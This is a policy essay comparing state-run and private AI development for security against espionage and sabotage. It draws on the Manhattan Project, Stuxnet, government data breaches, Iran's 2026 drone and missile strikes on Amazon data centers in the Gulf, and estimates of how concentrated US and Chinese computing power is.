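A government can search intelligence files for signs that a foreign service has recruited a job applicant, and it can prosecute leakers. It can also keep its most sensitive computers on networks isolated from the internet, close the airspace over a site, station troops there and leave it off public maps. Its counterintelligence officers may have a source in the rival's spy service who can warn them of a planned operation.

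Private American labs get little state protection. Harris and Harris point out that Chinese agencies spy on American companies but US agencies don't, so the Chinese government may at times know more about OpenAI's latest work than the US government does. A government running its own program would know what that program was doing. It could also accept delays more easily because it would have no customers to serve.

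The Manhattan Project is the best evidence that these measures can work. The US Army built secret towns at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford, employed more than 100,000 people at the peak, and told most of them nothing about the project's purpose. Germany and Japan never learned enough to interfere, and investigators confirmed no case of sabotage by either. The only known interruption by an enemy weapon came in March 1945, when one of the thousands of balloon bombs that Japan had released to drift across the Pacific happened to hit a power line and briefly shut down the reactors at Hanford.

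### Spies at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project did much worse at keeping secrets from the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist, and David Greenglass, an Army machinist, also passed on information. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American one. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

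Fuchs got through the vetting because the Americans accepted British assurances about him, although the British had old reports that he was a communist. The project's leaders also put speed ahead of strict security. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, overruled his own security officers to clear the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom he considered essential. Oppenheimer then persuaded Groves to let scientists at Los Alamos discuss their work across groups so they could solve problems faster. Fuchs could therefore learn about much more than his own calculations.

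A government in a race with Germany thus made the same kind of trade-off that critics blame on competition between private labs. The spies copied information without damaging the work, probably because Moscow had more to gain from an American bomb it could imitate than from a delayed one. Their success shows that the project's vetting could fail, but it is weaker evidence of how the project would have withstood sabotage by an ally.

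### Stuxnet at Natanz

Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, is a closer match for the sabotage of an AI program. The Iranian state owned it, guarded it and built its main halls underground. Its control computers had no connection to the internet, but they were still infected by Stuxnet, malware that most accounts attribute to the United States and Israel. Lewis (2020), who recounts the attack in a journal for former intelligence officers, describes it as the first known cyberattack to cause physical damage.

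The damage was to centrifuges, which spin at high speed to enrich uranium. Iran replaced about 1,000 of them in late 2009 or early 2010, according to Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* They called their assessment preliminary because this type of centrifuge often broke on its own, but they had not expected so many failures in so short a time.

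The plant recovered within about a year. The number of centrifuges enriching uranium rose from fewer than 4,000 at the low point to about 6,000 by late 2010 or early 2011, according to Albright's Institute for Science and International Security (2011). Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), which summarizes a newspaper account, reports that hundreds of replacement machines arrived soon after the old ones were removed, even though sanctions banned Iran from buying nuclear equipment.

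Experts disagree about how far the attack delayed the program. Lewis relays an estimate of a year and a half to two years, but Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that the evidence easily refutes the claim that Stuxnet stalled the program. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes a middle view from Jon Lindsay of the University of Toronto, who thought Stuxnet at best slowed enrichment for a while.

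Much of the disagreement comes from whether each side compares Iran's program with its own past or with how it would have grown without the attack. Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Barzashka conceded that it might otherwise have grown faster, but nobody can measure how much faster. The longest estimates of the delay depend on a guess about how many centrifuges Iran would have installed and kept running without the attack.

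Isolation and state guards therefore failed to keep the attackers out, but they probably limited who could attack. Few governments could have built a weapon for machines they could not reach over the internet. Iran's supply of replacement centrifuges kept the loss modest, and the attack made a repeat harder. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, Barzashka thought Stuxnet left Iran better off overall because Iran afterward guarded its plants more carefully while the rest of the world believed the program had suffered a major setback. Lewis describes no matching counterstrike at the time, though Iranian hackers targeted foreign companies in the following years.

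### Break-ins at American agencies

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on US federal employees, disclosed that hackers had copied files on about 22 million people. Most of the files came from background checks for security clearances and listed applicants' debts, foreign contacts and past drug use. The hackers also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints. US officials blamed China, which denied any government role. The agency's inspector general had criticized its security for years. Clearances are one of a state's main advantages over a private employer, but from the stolen files the hackers could learn who held clearances and how to put pressure on those people.

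The latest cases are three intrusions from late 2026. On December 4 the New York Times reported that US officials had become more confident that hackers linked to China were behind them. Sambad English's *China-linked hackers suspected of breaching CIA, FBI systems using AI tool* lists the targets as a system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyze public information, the FBI's National Crime Information Center, and the Agriculture Department. Officials had not established how serious the breaches were, and the Chinese embassy called such accusations disinformation.

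An FBI affidavit filed in August 2026 alleges a string of Chinese hacking operations since 2018 against targets that include the Senate, NASA and hospitals (de Guzman, 2026, *U.S. Says Chinese Hackers Targeted Senate, NASA, Hospitals, and More*). Sambad English also cites a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that one China-linked group used the same AI hacking tool against more than 200 organizations, including foreign ministries on several continents and American chip and defense companies.

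That campaign targeted both governments and companies, but it cannot show which defend themselves better, because nobody publishes the number of failed attempts.

Government systems can also depend on private ones. US officials have blamed another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, for a long intrusion into American telecommunications networks that threatened the FBI's wiretap systems. Phone companies own those networks, so government ownership of an AI program would not by itself protect the lines that carry its data.

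### Failures in Chinese state systems

The clearest sign of weakness in a Chinese state computing center came in February 2026, when an anonymous account offered to sell what it described as more than 10 petabytes of data from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin. The center serves over 6,000 clients, including defense agencies. The samples included files marked "secret" and drawings of missiles and bombs, according to Yee's CNN article *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers*. CNN could not verify where the data came from, but several experts who looked at the samples thought they were genuine.

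The person claiming responsibility told a researcher that copying the data took about six months and that nobody noticed. If that is true, an average of about 55 terabytes left the center every day. A lab protecting model weights of a few terabytes relies partly on noticing much smaller transfers. The Tianjin center does scientific computing for many outside clients and is not an AI lab, but it is state-run, handles military work, and apparently failed to notice losses on this scale.

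A seller has good reason to exaggerate, but Dakota Cary, a China consultant at the security firm SentinelOne, told Yee that poor cybersecurity had long been common across Chinese industries and organizations, and that Chinese policymakers admitted this. In an earlier case, a database that apparently held personal details of up to a billion Chinese citizens was left open on the internet for more than a year before someone tried to sell its contents in 2022. That seller said the data came from the Shanghai police.

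Contractors for China's security services have also failed to guard their files. In February 2024 someone posted hundreds of documents from i-Soon, a private company that hacked foreign targets for the police and intelligence agencies, including contracts, lists of targeted governments and employees' complaints about their pay. No one has publicly established who leaked them. As with American contractors, i-Soon's close ties to the state did not make its security good.

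Beijing has also accused the United States of attacking a state facility, the National Time Service Center, which sets the official time that China's banks, power grid and military rely on. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security said that the US National Security Agency had stolen information from the center's staff in 2022 and tried to get into one of its main timing systems in 2023 and 2024. The ministry claimed to have evidence but published none, according to Castanet's *China accuses US of cyberattack on national time center*. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson repeated the accusation in August 2026 and added that the Americans were preparing the means to disrupt the center.

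Even the ministry claims only that the Americans tried to reach the timing system, so this is weaker evidence of a failed defense than the Tianjin case. But it suggests Chinese officials think an American agency can reach their state facilities. President Trump told Fox News before his November summit with Xi Jinping that the two countries spy on each other and that he thought the United States did it better.

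### Failures that stay hidden

Closed states reveal fewer failures, so counting only known failures would make them look safer than they are. Americans learned about the personnel files because the agency had to tell the victims, and about the 2026 breaches because officials talked to reporters. The three Chinese data leaks became public because someone posted the material online or tried to sell it. If the Tianjin hacker had been a foreign intelligence officer, the center might still not know, and it probably wouldn't have said anything if it did. Cary told Yee that some interested governments may already have had the data.

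Natanz is an exception because international inspectors visited it regularly and recorded how many centrifuges were running. Albright's institute, the Washington Post and many later analysts relied on those records. No inspector counts the working servers in a Chinese data center, so a successful attack there could do as much damage as Stuxnet without leaving any public trace.

Successful defenses are just as hard to see. When a vetting officer turns away a spy, the case never becomes a news story, and agencies seldom describe an operation they stopped, because doing so might reveal how they detected it. The record of state programs therefore lists known failures but not the total number of attempts. Those failures are enough to disprove the idea that state control makes a program safe, but not to determine how often state control works.

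### Ownership or required security

The CIA breach affected only some of the systems the agency uses. Analysts who study public information need access to outside websites, so their system was connected to the internet. Classified systems generally are not, and an intelligence official cited in WSOC-TV's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026) said the intrusion did not disrupt any of them. The same government is responsible for both kinds of system, and the main difference is how much protection it requires for each.

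Other cases fit this pattern. The federal government owned the personnel files and the Chinese state ran the Tianjin center, yet neither was under rules as strict as those for a classified network. Private arms makers do work under strict rules, even on their own property. These cases can't give an exact share, but most of the protection people credit to state ownership seems to come from requirements that a government can also impose on a company.

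Strict requirements sometimes fail. In 2008 malicious software spread through the Pentagon's classified networks, and a deputy defense secretary later blamed a foreign intelligence agency. Edward Snowden, who worked for a contractor, took a vast number of secret NSA files in 2013 after passing a background check. Natanz was state-owned and had an isolated network, but two capable states still damaged it, if the usual attribution is right.

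Security work can also take a system offline without any attack. An internal network that the NSA uses for classified messages went down for a time in November 2026. KSL's *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says* reports that the Trump administration denied that a coordinated attack caused that month's outages, and that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed most of them on the rush to update systems before hackers could exploit them. An AI program under the same pressure could lose working time to similar outages.

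Ownership probably matters most for the willingness to make such sacrifices. A government that runs a lab can order it to stop serving customers and work on an isolated network the next day, whereas one that regulates a private lab has to write a rule, defend it in court and face complaints from investors. But Groves's choices at Los Alamos show that a state in a hurry may not use this power.

### A government project

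Harris and Harris made the fullest case for putting American AI development under the state's protection. They left open whether the government should nationalize the labs or hire them as contractors, but they wanted a new data center with security built in from the start. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had called for a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence in 2024. Supporters expect state control to provide a single vetted workforce on an isolated network, with counterintelligence officers who can legally look inside the lab.

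Securing a state-run project would slow it considerably. Harris and Harris admit that many of the necessary security measures would take months or years to develop, and moving the supply of key parts out of China would take years. They warn that if the project used the parts now on sale, it could build Chinese surveillance or sabotage devices into its own data center. Foreign nationals normally cannot hold American security clearances, so the project would either lose some of the labs' best researchers or make exceptions.

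Critics also object that merging the labs gives a rival a single target. Suppose four private labs each do a quarter of the country's leading AI work, and an attack on any one of them has a 60 percent chance of stopping that lab's work. A merged project is better guarded, so each attack is less likely to succeed, but one success stops all the work. The table treats the attacks as independent. A rival with four attacks hits each private lab once, or hits the merged project four times.

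| | Four private labs, 60% each | One project, 20% | One project, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of work lost to one attack | 15% | 20% | 5% |
| Expected share lost to four attacks | 60% | 59% | 19% |
| Chance that four attacks stop all work | 13% | 59% | 19% |

If an attack on the merged project has a 20 percent chance of success, the project is three times as hard to hit as a private lab, but the country's expected loss is higher from a single attack and almost the same from four. Merging clearly reduces expected losses only if the protection is far better, as Aschenbrenner's anonymous expert assumed when he put the odds of theft from something close to a government project in single digits. Even then, the country is more likely to lose everything than it would be with four labs.

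Supporters could reply that a single project could use several sites. The Manhattan Project enriched uranium at Oak Ridge and made plutonium at Hanford, partly so that the failure of one method would not end the effort. An AI project could split its chips among sites in the same way, though each site would then train smaller models or take longer.

A government project would also look more like a military target. Under the laws of war, an attacker may strike a facility that makes an effective contribution to military action if destroying it offers a definite advantage. A company that mostly sells software to offices can more easily argue that it fails this test than a secret government project can. Harris and Harris's proposal would make the problem worse, because the project would work from the beginning with operations that disrupt rival programs. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warned in 2025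 that a push of this kind would invite hostile countermeasures. But an attack on a government site is unmistakably an attack on the state, so a rival would have more reason to fear the response.

### Shared intelligence and required security levels

A more modest proposal is for intelligence agencies to tell private labs what they know. An agency might warn a lab that a supplier is a front company, or that a foreign service is trying to recruit one of its engineers. This would hardly slow research, and the labs would stay separate, so it wouldn't create a single target or make them look much more military. The NSA set up an AI Security Center in 2023 partly to work with industry in this way.

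The gain from government help depends on how much the agencies know and how freely they can share it. They can give classified warnings only to lab employees with clearances. The government also sometimes has no warning to give, as when intruders at the Office of Personnel Management went unnoticed for most of a year. The federal agency that defends civilian networks has lost staff to job cuts and has not had a Senate-confirmed leader for nearly two years, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). After the December report, Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee called for extending a 2015 law that gives companies legal protection when they share information about cyber threats.

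The government could instead require labs to meet a security level, such as RAND's SL4, and keep them private. Any slowdown from complying would affect every American lab, so none would fall behind an American competitor, though all of them might lose ground to Chinese labs. The labs would remain separate targets. Soldiers at the gates would make them look somewhat more military, but ordinary guards and inspectors would not necessarily do so.

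Such a rule would work only if inspectors could test the defenses directly. Anthropic said that RAND had no access to the company's systems when it made the recent assessments of Anthropic's security, Khaleej Times reports. A regulator could not rely on estimates made without such access.

American nuclear power plants show how this can work with private owners. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the kind of attacking force each plant must be able to stop and tests this with mock assaults. But federal rules don't require the owners to defend against an attack by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government, and leave that to the armed forces. A similar rule would make AI labs much harder for criminals and terrorists to damage, but it would leave open who defends them against China.

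## When states have retaliated against companies

American nuclear plant owners can leave defense against foreign governments to the armed forces. AI labs would need the same help only if states under attack strike back at companies, as Iran has done repeatedly since 2011. Iran has hit American banks, a Saudi oil company, a casino owner and Amazon's data centers in the Persian Gulf.

### Iran's reprisals of 2011 to 2014

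In December 2011, about 18 months after security researchers discovered Stuxnet, Iranian hackers began flooding the websites of American banks with so much traffic that customers could not log in. The fullest account is an indictment that the US Justice Department unsealed in March 2016, charging seven men who worked for two Iranian companies. Prosecutors say those companies were acting for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader.

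According to the indictment, the attacks were sporadic until September 2012 and then came almost every week until the middle of 2013. They hit 46 companies, mostly in finance, on at least 176 days. On some days hundreds of thousands of customers lost online access to their accounts, and the companies spent tens of millions of dollars dealing with the attacks. The hackers took no customer data. Prosecutors also charged one of the seven with getting into the control system of a small dam owned by the local government in Rye, New York.

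Saudi Aramco suffered much worse damage on August 15, 2012, when malicious software erased the data on its office computers. Leon Panetta, then US defense secretary, said in October that more than 30,000 machines had become useless. He called it probably the most destructive attack the private sector had seen, although the Saudi government owned Aramco. Oil production ran on separate systems and continued. Aramco announced within two weeks that it had restored its main internal networks.

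Panetta stopped short of blaming Iran for the Aramco attack. The National Security Agency did blame Iran, in a 2013 internal note that The Intercept published two years later. The agency noted that Iran's own oil industry had suffered a similar attack in April 2012, four months before Aramco's, and described the bank attacks as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear program. If the agency was right, Iran responded to an attack on its oil industry by attacking a rival's oil company, and to the sabotage of Natanz, for which it had no equivalent target within reach, by attacking banks.

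The attack on Las Vegas Sands, an American casino company, had a more personal motive. In October 2013 its chief executive, Sheldon Adelson, publicly suggested that the United States should set off a nuclear weapon in the Iranian desert as a warning. In February 2014 hackers erased data on thousands of the company's computers. Press reports put the cost at $40 million or more. A year later James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that Iranian actors were behind both this attack and the ones on the banks. North Korea launched a similar attack on Sony Pictures in late 2014 over a comedy about killing its leader.

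These victims shared weak protection more than private ownership. Aramco and the dam were both government-owned. The banks spent heavily on security but had not prepared for floods of traffic on that scale. Iran could also hit all of these targets without starting a war. Nearly three years after the bank attacks ended, the United States responded with criminal charges against men it could not arrest.

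Iran has also answered attacks by striking military targets. In January 2020, after the United States killed General Qassem Soleimani, it fired ballistic missiles at an air base in Iraq that housed American troops. In June 2025, after American bombers attacked the Fordow nuclear site, it fired missiles at an American base in Qatar. It took responsibility for both strikes. When it attacked companies in those years, it used hackers or denied involvement, as it did after the 2019 drone and missile attack on Aramco's oil plants. A list of the companies Iran has attacked therefore covers only part of its retaliation.

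### The strikes on Amazon

In the 2026 war, Iran openly attacked a company. At the start of March, its drones damaged three data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain, belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls the attack the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centers. Government data centers had already been targeted. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Russia had aimed a cruise missile at a Ukrainian government data center early in its invasion.

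Iran almost certainly meant to hit the two sites in the UAE. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that these drones can easily hit something as large as a data center, and that Iran had been striking other Gulf targets fairly precisely.

Accounts differ on whether Iran deliberately targeted the AWS data center in Bahrain. AWS described a drone strike close to its building, and RUSI's analysts attribute the damage to debris. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iran's Fars News Agency claimed the site was a deliberate target. UNIDIR counts all three sites as targets, while Asia Times calls the Bahrain case less clear.

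The first UAE site caught fire at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time on March 1, according to an AWS statement quoted by 404 Media. That was afternoon in the UAE, so accounts that place the strikes before sunrise have probably mixed up the time zones. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of AWS's status updates, records the first sign of trouble in Bahrain about 17 hours later, on the morning of March 2 local time. The Bahrain damage therefore probably came from a separate attack. The timing doesn't show what the drone was aimed at, because a near miss would look the same whether or not the data center was the target, and Iran had good reason to claim a lucky hit as deliberate.

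### Why the backup sites failed together

The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off their power, and the water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Banks, payment services, ride-hailing and food delivery apps and business software stopped working across the region. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the disruption lasted more than 24 hours.

AWS divides each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. Iranian drones disabled two of the three zones in AWS's UAE region. The third was undamaged, but some of its services developed faults because they depended on the other two. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) emphasizes that several zones went down at the same time.

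This kind of backup works well against accidents, which seldom happen in two places at once. If each zone has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month and the failures are independent, two particular zones will fail in the same month about once in 10,000 months. An enemy can disable both on the same day, so the spare capacity gives much less protection against an attack than against accidents.

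In Bahrain, AWS first expected to restore the damaged zone within hours, then said it would take at least a day, and then stopped giving estimates. It urged customers to move their work to other regions, and most did. Disruption to a second zone in April took the whole region offline.

In September AWS said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the UAE zones. It said the Bahrain damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (*Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, Reuters, in The Times of Israel). AWS will give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027, at least ten months after the first strike there, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

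Customers with copies of their data in other countries lost much less. But Gulf governments require sensitive data to stay inside their borders, according to *Tham vọng lớn của vùng Vịnh mắc kẹt giữa làn đạn Iran*, the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's summary of an article in the American magazine Responsible Statecraft. The rules are meant to give these governments control over their data, but they also leave more of it within range of Iranian missiles. Frederic Schneider, an analyst cited in the article, suggests storing copies outside the Middle East but under Gulf law.

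In 2022, Ukraine moved government data out of its own buildings and into commercial data centers elsewhere in Europe. These private, foreign-owned sites were safer because Russia was unlikely to bomb a building in a NATO country.

### The later strikes in Bahrain

Iran kept returning to Amazon's sites in Bahrain, but accounts of the later strikes disagree about dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened, or what Iran claimed | Who confirmed it |
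|---|---|---|
| March 2 | A drone strike nearby damaged one zone | AWS |
| Around March 24 | Drone activity disrupted the region again | Reuters reported it, but AWS's public dashboard did not list a new event |
| April 1 | A fire broke out at a company's site after an Iranian attack | Bahrain's interior ministry, without naming the company |
| July 21 | Iran said it had fired several cruise missiles at Amazon's main site | Nobody at the time |
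| About July 24 | Iran said it had destroyed an Amazon building | Nobody at the time |

*AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) dates the first Bahrain attack to April 30, which is too late. On March 24, w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) was already describing a second disruption. On April 2, *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) relayed the Financial Times' account of the next strike, which News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026) dated to April 1. April 30 may be the date of an update on AWS's dashboard.

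The July strikes are harder to confirm. Altawell (2026), in *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, noted that nobody had independently verified the first claim, while Goldman, writing in August, treats it as fact and mentions satellite images of extensive damage. Newsit's *Φρουροί της Επανάστασης* (2026), a Greek report, is the source for the second claim and says that neither Amazon nor Bahrain had commented on it. By then the Bahrain region had been offline for about three months, so new missiles could destroy more equipment and delay rebuilding but could not interrupt service.

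### Iran's reasons and its threats

Iran's explanation for its strikes on companies changed during the war. After the first strikes, Fars said Iran wanted to find out what part the data centers played in the enemy's military and intelligence work. About ten days later, an Iranian news agency listed technology companies' sites that Iran considered fair targets. According to Goldman, there were 29 sites, belonging to companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. The Intercept (2026) reports that the sites were listed as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure".

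At the end of March the IRGC named 18 companies as legitimate targets, including Cisco, Oracle, Nvidia and G42, an Emirati AI company. This time the stated reason was their alleged links to the assassination of Iranian officials. International Business Times (2026) reports that the IRGC also advised the companies' employees to leave their workplaces. The April 1 strike in Bahrain came a day later.

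On April 3 an Iranian general published a video threatening that Iran would strike Stargate UAE if President Trump carried out his threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. The video showed satellite images of the site, a campus in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and others are building with G42. Small Wars Journal values the campus at $30 billion. Its first 200 megawatts were originally due to start running in 2026, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026).

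Stargate is the closest thing in this war to an AI lab's own data center. In June, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum to end the war, but American strikes resumed on July 8. When the United States then hit the building site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, the IRGC announced that it had fired missiles at Amazon in Bahrain in response. The announcement, quoted in the Russian state media report *IRGC Attacks Amazon’s Bahrain Data Center to Retaliate for US Strikes* (Sputnik, 2026), did not claim an attack on Stargate. Iran may not have counted an unfinished plant as meeting its condition for attacking Stargate, or it may have preferred a target it had already hit. It also gave a military reason in a separate message about the strike, saying that Amazon provides cloud services for American intelligence work.

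### The strike on Sepah Bank

Both sides' data centers came under attack. Early on March 11, a missile hit a Tehran building belonging to Bank Sepah, a state-owned bank that pays much of Iran's military. The Jerusalem Post calls the building a data center, but IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026) calls it a branch. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) says the strike destroyed it while the bank was processing soldiers' pay. An Iranian military spokesman blamed Israel and the United States.

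An apparent cyberattack had disrupted Sepah and another state bank, Melli, the day before the missile strike. Online banking was still down on the day of the strike and only card payments worked, so outsiders can't separate the missile's effects from the cyberattack's.

Nobody outside Iran seems to know how quickly Sepah recovered. The Jerusalem Post expected a delay in military pay. Amazon published notices of its losses and later admitted that it could not recover some data, while most of the information about Sepah comes from Israeli media and Iranian outlets based abroad. Still, the two cases show that a state-owned data center in a closed society withstood a missile no better than a private one in the Gulf.

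SMEX, a digital rights group, cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces also hit at least two data centers in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the IRGC. Goldman counts at least five data centers that Iran or the United States had attacked by early August.

Iran responded to the strike on Bank Sepah by announcing that it had a "free hand" to attack economic targets. Two days later, a drone caused minor damage to a building in Dubai's international financial center, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Iran appears to have retaliated in kind, much as it did after an attack on its oil industry in 2012.

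### Soft, or close and American

Analysts disagree about why Iran chose Amazon. Dennis Murphy, the Georgia Tech doctoral student who wrote the Asia Times article, thinks the data centers may have been "targets of opportunity". They are large and fairly fragile and had no air defenses of their own. He points out that Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and also hit airports and hotels.

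The data partly support him. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, an analysis for the Middle East Institute, reports that Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by May 6, and that a total of 403 had got through. Reports describe about five strikes on or near Amazon's sites in that period, little more than 1 percent of those that got through. Iran publicly named data centers as targets and struck them more than once, but they were evidently not its main target.

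Others take Iran's military explanation more seriously. Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and the US military uses AWS to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work. But American rules generally require cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on US bases, and Just Security said it knew of no special permission to store such data in the Gulf. RUSI's analysts think Iran almost certainly did not know whether American or Israeli forces were using the buildings it hit, so it could not have counted on hurting those forces.

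RUSI suggests that Iran also wanted to punish Gulf governments and President Trump for the war. Technology companies drive much of the growth in American share prices, so attacking one put pressure on Trump. RUSI notes that Alibaba and other Chinese companies also have data centers in the region. Those should have served equally well if Iran had wanted only a soft target, but every technology company that reports name on Iran's lists was American except G42, an American partner. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, told Goldman that to Iran, Amazon "might as well have an American flag painted all over it".

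Nationality and softness probably both mattered, at different stages. Iran wanted American targets within range of its weapons, including military bases, which it did attack. Among the American targets, a data center was valuable and poorly defended, and Iran could claim that it served the enemy's military. Private ownership played little part. The same campaign hit airports and refineries, some of them state-owned, and the other side targeted a state-owned bank.

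### Whether the strikes worked

Soliman argues the attacks failed. He thinks Iran wanted investors to doubt that the Gulf was safe enough for AI, but the reasons for building there had not changed. Gulf governments pay for much of the construction with state funds that can wait decades for a return. Energy there is cheap, and the region is close to users in South Asia and East Africa. He cites the investment firm Brookfield's confirmation that its $20 billion data center partnership in Qatar would go ahead. He also thinks the interception of about 95 percent of the weapons shows that data centers can be defended.

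He repeated the argument in July in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions*, five days before Iran said it had again fired cruise missiles at Amazon.

Some later evidence supports Soliman. In May the UAE announced that it had received its first shipments of Nvidia's most advanced chips (The National, 2026), and construction in the region has continued. But he relied partly on Gulf officials, who had an incentive to sound confident, and he acknowledged that some American companies were waiting to see how the war ended.

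He also wrote before AWS admitted that it had lost data permanently. In September Reuters reported that the UAE was revising its plans for a major AI campus and considering spreading the buildings out, putting some underground and making them resistant to blasts. Goldman reports that insurance for data centers has become much more expensive, where companies can get it at all. A security firm quoted in The Nightly's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* estimates that protective features such as perimeter walls would add 5 to 7 percent to construction costs. The firm sells such features, though, and an insurer told Goldman that not much can protect these buildings from bombs and drones.

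Iran's strikes did not stop data center construction, but they made it slower to plan and more expensive. Whether that counts as failure depends on what Iran wanted. Just Security describes the attacks on Gulf states as an attempt to push Washington toward a ceasefire. If so, the strikes on data centers were a small part of the pressure, and nobody can say how much they contributed to the June memorandum.

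Iran's threat to attack Stargate if the United States bombed Iranian power plants may have had more effect than its actual strikes. As of late May, the United States had not bombed the plants. But the threat also implicitly covered Gulf power and desalination plants, and the region's governments had far more to fear from losing those than from losing a data center.

### What the Gulf says about Ohio and China

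Iran struck in third countries during an open war, and its missiles can't reach the American mainland. The Gulf strikes are therefore weak evidence about whether a state would sabotage a lab in California or a data center in Ohio, especially if it is not already at war.

They are also weak evidence about China, which has far more to lose than Iran did and has usually retaliated against companies by using its own laws. In 2017 Lotte, a private South Korean company, gave up a golf course so that the US military could install a missile defense system that Beijing opposed. Chinese officials soon closed most of Lotte's supermarkets in China, citing fire safety. In May 2023, seven months after Washington sharply tightened its controls on advanced chips, China cited security risks and barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products made by Micron, an American memory chip company.

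In both cases Beijing chose companies within its legal reach and never had to admit that it was retaliating. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so they have no shops there to close. Apple and Tesla make and sell a great deal there. China's usual form of retaliation would therefore fall mostly on American companies other than the AI labs. But neither case was a response to sabotage. If an American agency damaged a Chinese data center, Beijing might consider closing shops too mild a response.

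## How well each side absorbs a loss

If Beijing did sabotage American AI, one successful attack would probably stop only one company. Defenders of private ownership can therefore counter that the industry may be harder to stop than a merged government project, even if it may also be easier to attack.

### How much sits in one place

The five largest AI data centers that Epoch AI has mapped are all American, and each has a different owner.

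| Site | Owner | Thousand H100 equivalents | Rough share of US total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475 | 5% |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1,019 | 4% |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 818 | 3% |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770 | 3% |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769 | 3% |

The last column is an estimate that assumes computing power is proportional to electricity use. The five sites use 28 percent of the electricity at the 99 sites on Epoch AI's map, and Epoch AI thinks those 99 hold 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, so the five would hold about 13 percent of the world total. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The five sites would therefore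 hold about 18 percent of the American total, though the share could be anywhere from 12 to 31 percent because the map's coverage is uncertain.

Losing Colossus 2 would therefore deprive the United States of about a twentieth of its computing power. SpaceXAI would lose a far larger share of its own, because its other Memphis site had less than a fifth as much computing power as Colossus 2, according to an early 2026 estimate. The counterargument holds for the country but much less for the company, and the company's loss might be enough for a rival that wanted only to stop the leading lab.

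China also has several competing developers, so it would not lose everything at once either. The clearest difference between the countries is how much computing power each has. On these estimates, destroying 500,000 H100 equivalents would remove about 2 percent of American computing power and 13 percent of China's. The five American sites together probably have more computing power than all of China.

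China's chips may also be more spread out than America's. Huawei's Horinger campus, for example, has perhaps 2 percent of China's total, though larger Chinese sites may be missing from Epoch's map. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk hopes that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate of China's compute.

China may also concentrate its chips to catch up. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, predicts that China will pool its resources in clusters of 100,000 or more AI chips so that at least one lab can nearly match the Americans in training. Doing so would leave more of the country's scarce chips in one place.

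### Moving work to another site

When a lab loses a building, the easiest work to move is answering customers' questions with a finished model, because the lab usually runs copies of the model in several data centers. Training a leading model is harder to move because it takes a very large number of chips with fast connections between them, and few sites have enough.

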